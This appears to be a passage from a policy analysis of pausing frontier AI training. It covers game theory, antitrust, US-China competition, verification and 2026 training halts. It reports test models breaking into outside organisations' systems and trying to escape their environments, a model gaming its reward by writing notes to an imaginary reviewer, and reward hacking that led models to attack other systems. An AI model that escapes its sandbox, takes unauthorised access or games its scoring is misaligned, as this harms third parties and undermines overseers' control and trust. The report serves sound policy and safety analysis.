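- Both continue: 60 × 0.8 = 48
- Only A pauses: 20 × 0.9 = 18

If B pauses, A gets 90 by continuing and 60 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 48 by continuing and 18 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 48 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

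Now raise the risk to 50% if one company continues and 60% if both do. If B pauses, A gets only 50 by continuing, so it prefers to pause and get 60. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, with 24 against 10. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. A joint pause would now hold without any enforcement, but A has to believe that B will take part. If p is the chance that B pauses, A should pause when:

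60p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 24(1 − p)

This works out at p above 58%.

Verification can produce the same change even at the original, lower risk. Suppose inspectors would expose a secret training run after one month, and the other company would then resume training. If A cheated, it would train alone for one month and race for the other eleven, which is worth 90 × 1/12 + 48 × 11/12 = 51.5, less than 60. A would again do better by cheating if the run stayed secret for more than about three and a half months.

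A penalty also works. Suppose a company that breaks a joint pause can expect to lose 40, for example because it faces a fine of 80 and a 50% chance of getting caught. Continuing alone is then worth only 50. If a law imposes the same penalty on any company that continues, even when others continue too, A prefers to pause whatever the others do.

| Version of the game | Both pause | Only A continues | Both continue | Only A pauses | How sure A must be that B will pause |
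|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 90 | 48 | 18 | A never pauses |
| Larger shared risk | 60 | 50 | 24 | 10 | 58% |
| Verification | 60 | 51.5 | 48 | 45.5 | 23% |
| Penalty for breaking a joint pause | 60 | 50 | 48 | 18 | 75% |
| Penalty for anyone who continues | 60 | 50 | 8 | 18 | A always pauses |

Verification requires much less trust than a penalty for breaking a deal, because a company that pauses soon finds out if the others haven't and can resume training.

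Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a similar example with two countries. In it, a country that built superintelligence while its rival held back would face a 50% risk of human extinction. The risk would be 60% if the rival built it first and 10% if neither rushed. With the values used above, going slowly together is worth 54 and rushing alone is worth 50, so a country could sensibly hold back if it expected its rival to do the same.

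The result depends heavily on what the players believe. With these values, A holds back without verification or a penalty only if it thinks continuing alone carries a risk above 40%. A company that puts the risk at 10% is still in the prisoner's dilemma, however high its rival puts it. If a clear lead were worth 70 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 14%. Carlsmith adds that a player who dismisses the danger entirely may not even want a joint pause.

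More players make a pause harder. If five companies must all stop for it to work, each needs to be 58% sure that the other four will all stop, or about 87% sure of each one if their decisions are independent. But if two careless projects raised the risk to 90%, A would do better by pausing even while B continued, with a payoff of 10 rather than 6.

A pause would also postpone AI's benefits, whereas the example assumes that it removes the danger with no downside. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Carlsmith estimates that even if safe superintelligence would end those deaths and every other threat to civilisation, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

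### Pledges to pause if others do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the staff who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against any company slowing down alone. Companies have sometimes halted training after an incident, but no leading developer has offered to stop training for long while its rivals continue.

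In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic instead wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions for this pause. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check the others. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

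A player in a stag hunt would make a pledge like Anthropic's. But the pledge is worded as an expectation, and the verification systems it requires do not exist yet, so Anthropic gave up very little by making it.

Many critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the call, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. It also cites an analyst who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. Fortune (2026) thought a joint pause was unlikely because three of the main developers were preparing to go public. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* replied sarcastically that the American economy now depends on the dream of AI.

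Anthropic could be both sincere and self-interested. A market leader gains the most from freezing everyone's position, so its rivals have a good reason to reject its terms. A better test of its sincerity is whether it helps build ways to verify commitments. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Amodei calls the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

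Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" seems to conflict with the June pledge, but the two are consistent if he thinks authoritarian states will never meet the pledge's conditions. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thinks a year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

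Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. A company may well publish a safety report to attract good engineers, but it is much less likely to give up a year of progress for them.

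In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. Carlsmith's argument suggests a different objection. In a stag hunt, predicting that others will not cooperate can make the prediction come true. When the head of a leading developer calls a pause infeasible, rivals have less reason to expect that company to join one.

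### Antitrust law

Companies that trusted one another might still break the law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

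Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, but one that makes a formal agreement with its competitors faces a great deal. If each company instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who could trigger a pause, the arrangement would be easier to defend but still risky. The inspections and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

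Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that companies would have a much stronger case if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development timetable. This is sensible legal advice, but each company would still worry about the others' timetables.

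Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies coordinated, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with it. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

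The suit looks weak if it relies only on public statements. Praising a proposal is different from promising to follow it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not on its own establish an agreement. But the prospect of years in court could discourage companies from discussing a pause at all.

In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspected the companies of trying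 to protect themselves from competitors.

The Justice Department was somewhat more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That policy could help developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI.

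Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Such a letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. With such a law, companies also wouldn't have to guess what their American rivals will do. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a good reason to ask Congress for a mandatory limit.

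### The United States and China

A limit on American companies alone could hand the lead in AI to China. Alberto reports that President Trump responded to the pacing proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports tighter controls on chips and better protection against model theft. Falling behind is worth far less than the 20 in the example above if it could mean a lasting military disadvantage.

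Supporters of a slowdown reply that the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts it at around seven. China would probably take longer than that to catch up, since a halt would leave it no newer American models to copy. The United States could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

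China also has far less compute, having received only about a seventh as much as the United States since 2022. This gap protects the American lead best under a high cap, which restricts American companies least. A Chinese developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would need eight years to pass a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only a month to pass one of 10^25.

Racing ahead may not preserve the American lead either. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a powerful model soon after they built it. Slower development would leave less to steal and give companies time to improve their security. This could even increase the American lead at the highest capability levels, but only if the companies used the time well.

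Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress would slow without new American models, so these replies rely on informed guesses. They are a reasonable case for an American slowdown of several months, perhaps a year, but a cap lasting many years would need China's participation.

Chinese state media have criticized Amodei's plan. The Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Their objection makes sense in the example above. If a joint pause froze the American lead, China would get 20, the payoff for being behind, instead of 60. In the stag hunt it could get 50 by continuing alone, so it would refuse. Negotiators would have to offer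 China something more, such as access to chips or to the benefits of existing models.

The US and Chinese governments have some contact on AI safety. In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline could help the two sides find out whether they see the same dangers, though it commits neither to slowing down.

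### Checking an agreement and leaving it

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea an extremely complex form of arms control. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

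They think inspectors could manage the first task, because inspectors could switch off any chips whose use they could not confirm. New chips are also fairly easy to follow from the factory, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Undeclared chips are the weak point, especially under a low cap. Finding them should get easier over time if inspectors track all new chips, because only chips that existed when the agreement began could then be missing.

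An agreement also needs terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and it should lapse entirely. They mostly set out how one country could leave. Some require a country to give notice and describe the extraordinary events that led to its decision. The United States used this procedure to leave a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after six months' notice. North Korea said it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United Nations does not accept its withdrawal as legitimate.

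For AI, the paper recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. This is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice straight away would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. A longer period would give the other members more warning, but it could leave a member bound by the limit while an outsider overtook it. Governments are also more likely to join an agreement they can easily leave, and a country with a lawful way out has less reason to cheat.

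The paper proposes combining this exit with a fixed initial term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit. Governments could then start before agreeing on what counts as safe, though companies might spend the term preparing to race when it ended.

The proposed Manchester Compact will test how interested governments are in acting together. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that his government would pursue it while chairing the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It would not cap training compute. Governments can easily endorse human oversight in general terms, so their response to independent checks will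 reveal the most about their interest. If the United States and China both let outsiders examine their leading developers, they will have accepted a condition that any joint limit would require.

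## Training halts at AI companies after incidents and internal crises

No frontier developer is publicly known to have stopped all of its training over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after models they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Both halts mainly affected reinforcement learning, and most of the work had restarted within about six weeks.

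### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then restored more limited access fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company shelved the research model involved in the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*.

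Smaller training runs and tests continued after the two weeks, and work on customer products carried on throughout. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI had another reason besides the breach. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its internal safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Axios reported that by 30 July, Sam Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The breach probably caused the two-week pause, while concern about Astra helps explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

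OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after tightening security and monitoring. If the hold began when the company disclosed the breach on 21 July, it lasted 38 days. Under the new rules, automated monitors alert staff to suspicious behaviour, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

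Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. To support the release, OpenAI had simulated the test that led to the breach. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a more capable model may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

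Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the breach. Explaining what went wrong does not confirm which training runs had stopped, and the public dates of the halt come from OpenAI. The company told the White House that it was delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had promised to do something like this. Forlini reports that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level, so the halt is some evidence that written commitments matter. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the policy. Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause in February 2026. The next halt may therefore depend more on executives' judgment at the time than on any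 written rule.

The company also missed two chances to stop earlier. About two months before the breach, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

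### Anthropic's pause in the same summer

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 23 July, it found signs that Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have, and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The UK AI Security Institute then reported 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

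Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in "environments", or sets of automatically scored tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks, but gives no start date. If this pause also began on 23 July, the environments that had restarted by 31 August were out of use for at most 39 days. The halt did not cover lower-risk environments or pretraining.

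Before restarting, Anthropic added a monitor that watches models as they work. It also strengthened isolation for the computers used in its cybersecurity tests and set stricter rules for outside testers running them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which had also examined OpenAI's breach.

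The public learned of Anthropic's training pause only on 31 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That statement is compatible with the later disclosure, because pausing certain tasks is a much smaller step than pausing a model. But a list of halts compiled in mid-August would probably have counted Anthropic among the companies that had not paused.

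The companies had a good technical reason to focus their halts on reinforcement learning. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. Stopping pretraining would have done little about this problem, so a well-designed response to the next incident may again let most training continue.

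Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* summarizes OpenAI and Anthropic's position as "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also quotes a commentator who saw the pauses as a success for July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The letter may have made it easier to announce a pause, but each company had a serious security problem to fix anyway.

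### Google and Meta

Meta and Google had similar incidents, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training, but Meta and Google do not appear to have announced a halt. When Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan called it the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI, although Meta had reported its incident weeks earlier. Google's incident became public later in September. Meta or Google may have paused some training or testing without saying so, as Anthropic did for most of August.

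### Leadership crises and resignations

No internal crisis at an AI company is known to have stopped training. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back. Emmett Shear, one of the interim chief executives, had publicly favoured slowing AI development two months earlier. But he was in charge for only about two days and would have struggled to halt training while nearly all the staff were threatening to quit.

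OpenAI had planned to open a store for customised versions of ChatGPT that November, but the crisis delayed it until January. A training run needs less attention from senior managers than a product launch, so it can more easily continue through a week of chaos.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up their team. The company responded later that month by setting up a new safety committee but went ahead with training, announcing in the same statement that it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

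A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry around the start of September 2026. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the departing researcher said people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei called for slower development soon afterwards. Neither company announced a new halt in response, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

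A resignation puts less pressure on a company to halt training than a security breach does. After a breach, engineers can find the fault, fix it and restart. When someone resigns because the whole enterprise seems too dangerous, the company has no specific fault to fix, and it has lost an employee who might have argued for a halt from the inside.

### Delays without an incident

Anthropic has also delayed work when no model had broken into anything.

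| When | Reason | What waited | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concern that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help make biological weapons | Release | About a week |
| February 2026 | Mythos Preview had learned to game its scoring | Nothing, but Anthropic discarded some training | Three days of training lost |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public | General release | About four months |
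| April 2026 | Flawed reinforcement learning environments | Changes to the environments | About a month |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

In the first case, safety staff raised their concern just before the release, while Anthropic was under pressure from competitors and completing an investment round that valued it at over $61 billion. Amodei ordered further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei later called the delay "painful", which suggests that postponing a release by even a week can be hard.

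During training in February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless caveats to win a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and continued. In April, it stopped adding or changing environments for about a month so that staff could check them, and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Neither measure stopped frontier training as a whole. Anthropic disclosed both in its August report.

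The longest delay was to a model's release. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by the blog Tech Trenches. The company kept developing models during those months, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does little to slow a company that can use the model for its own research.

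All the delays in the table come from Anthropic. The company may be more cautious than its rivals, or it may simply tell the public more about what it does.

### The pretraining delay and the 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

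On 26 October, Anthropic published the securities filing that American companies must make before selling shares to the public. Under risks to investors, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. In November, Anthropic presented what seems to be the same delay as an example of responsible behaviour.

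In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not pace frontier development alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. Investors did not seem worried by the announcement, as the shares rose 15.9% that day. However, Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking certain stock indexes had to buy shares at that day's close.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or eight to twelve hours for each week of delay.

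The estimate is low because staff can keep developing better methods while the run waits, then use them when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than the model's estimate, but even an effect three times as large would amount to about a week. The delay may be more useful for what Anthropic does during it, since theft of a powerful model could undo much of the benefit of developing it carefully.

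Anthropic's 14-day rule, a short version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, could have a larger effect than the six-week delay if the company keeps to it, because it applies again with every new model. Safety work with the new model is exempt. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. However, Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and could drop it.

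Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work. The blog still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because making false statements in a securities filing is legally risky. Even so, investors can't tell how much work stopped.

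The six METR employees with access to Anthropic could perhaps check by asking to see the training schedule and the records of who used a new model during its first 14 days, but Amodei did not say that anyone would do this. thezvi says that companies are giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. After four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company removed the most important evidence from their public report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses that this access depends on company policy, so a developer could withdraw it when it mattered most.

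### How often an incident has led to a halt

The clearest set of cases is the four frontier developers known to have had a model break into outside systems during testing in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each company counts once, however many break-ins it had. A halt means the company stopped some training because of the incident. The withdrawal of two Claude models in June does not count, because the government ordered it and it affected sales rather than training. Anthropic's pretraining delay does not count either, because Amodei denied that an incident caused it.

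On this definition, two of the four halted, a rate of 50%. Four cases say very little about the next one, and a Jeffreys prior gives a standard way to show how little. The method starts with no strong opinion about the true rate. After h halts in n cases, it describes the plausible rates with this probability distribution:

Beta(h + ½, n − h + ½)

For two halts in four cases, the distribution is Beta(2.5, 2.5), with 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%. The table shows how other definitions change the result.

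| Cases | Meaning of a halt | Halts | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | Any training | 2 of 4 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| Four developers | The largest planned run | 1 of 4 | 25% | 3% to 72% |
| Four developers | All frontier training | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 44% |
| Four developers | Most reinforcement learning or pretraining, for over three months | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 44% |
| Four developers and OpenAI's two earlier warnings | Any training | 2 of 6 | 33% | 8% to 71% |
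| Four developers and the three internal crises | Any training | 2 of 7 | 29% | 6% to 65% |

The definition of a halt matters more than the choice of cases. The estimated chance that a developer will pause some training after a serious incident is roughly even. None of the four cases involved a halt to all frontier training, but that doesn't make one impossible, and the method still allows a rate as high as 44%. The rate could just as well be 1%, and the reasons for the partial halts favour a low figure, because both companies found a specific fault that they could work on while other training continued.

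Counting only pauses of at least three months gives the same result as counting only full halts. A few of Anthropic's high-risk environments, or OpenAI's smaller experiments, may have stayed on hold for that long, but they were a small part of either company's training. The four-month delay of Mythos was long enough, but it would count only if release delays were included.

### Undisclosed and connected cases

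Many incidents may be missing from this count. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened in April, but the company didn't find them until July, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed them. According to its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic later found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million records. It found nothing else as serious. Other developers may have searched less thoroughly or not disclosed what they found. Evidence of another incident involving OpenAI agents emerged in early September, and Fortune (2026) reported it just after Astra's release.

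Companies cannot halt training over incidents they have not noticed, so counting undetected incidents would lower the share that led to a halt. Companies may also hide halts. California law requires them to report certain safety incidents, but they can stop and restart training without telling anyone. Two of the four known incidents led to a halt. If there were four more that outsiders never heard about, the rate would be between 25%, if none of them led to a halt, and 75%, if all of them did.

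The known cases are also closely connected. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Both companies were preparing to go public, and employees at both had just signed the same letter. Once OpenAI had announced a pause, Anthropic had less to lose by admitting to one. The range of 12% to 88% is too narrow because it assumes that the four cases are independent.

An alternative is to treat the summer of 2026 as a single episode and ask whether at least one developer halted some training. At least one did, so the count is one out of one, and the same method gives a range of 15% to 100%. The connection could also make halts more likely to spread. If one developer stops after a serious incident, its rivals may search for the same fault, and any that find it would have their own reason to pause.

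## Halts in other technologies after accidents and alarms

The AI halts of 2026 were few, partial and closely connected, so they offer little evidence of how an industry behaves over many years. Older technologies have a much longer record of halts, and eight of the best known differ widely in who ordered them and how much work stopped.

| Halt | Trigger | Imposed by | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
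|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Fear of fallout | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union, each for itself | All their test explosions | 34 months | None agreed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A plan to put tumour virus genes into gut bacteria | Scientists | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Rules for containment |
| Reactor licences, 1979–80 | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | New operating licences | 11 months to the first low-power licence, 17 to the first full one | New safety requirements |
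| Gene therapy, from 1999 | Death of Jesse Gelsinger | Food and Drug Administration | One institute's human trials | Never resumed there | Better oversight of the trials |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explosion | Interior Department | New deepwater wells | 4.5 months, 9 to the first comparable permit | New safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Mishaps at government laboratories | White House and health agencies | Federal funding for some virus experiments | 38 months | A new review policy |
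| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Two crashes | Aviation regulators | All passenger flights | 20 months in the US | Approved software and pilot training |
| Cruise's driverless cars, from 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | California, then Cruise itself | One company's driverless service | Never resumed | Proof of safety |

### Scientists and funders

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different sources, followed an alarm rather than an accident. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz dropped it, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere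 to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Other recombinant DNA work could continue.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most of the work go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, that meant laboratory coats and no eating at the bench. The riskiest experiments allowed needed air locks, showers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, including those with toxin genes or highly dangerous pathogens.

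OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same in 2026 when they stopped the riskiest part of their training, added containment and restarted. The biologists who paused in 1974 had little money at stake, but even they felt commercial pressure. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Yi adds that researchers in San Francisco later broke the Asilomar rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. A frontier developer has far more to lose by waiting, so commercial pressure would probably threaten a voluntary pause sooner.

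Gain-of-function research makes a virus more dangerous in order to learn how it might evolve. Scientists held a year-long voluntary moratorium on some bird flu work after two groups made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* explains that the U.S. government then paused funding in October 2014, a few months after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. Neither mishap involved making a virus more dangerous, which shows that an accident can halt related work that did not cause it.

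Officials expected the review of gain-of-function research to finish in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but it took until December 2017. The government had promised to keep the research pause in place until it adopted a new policy. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that an expert board commissioned a 1,000-page risk assessment and finished its advice in June 2016, but officials needed another 18 months to turn that advice into eight criteria for approving projects.

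The pause lasted a long time partly because it affected so few people. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that it covered 21 projects and that officials later exempted ten. The pause also needed no new law, because the government was paying for the research. Frontier developers pay for their own training, so a president could not stop it by withholding funding.

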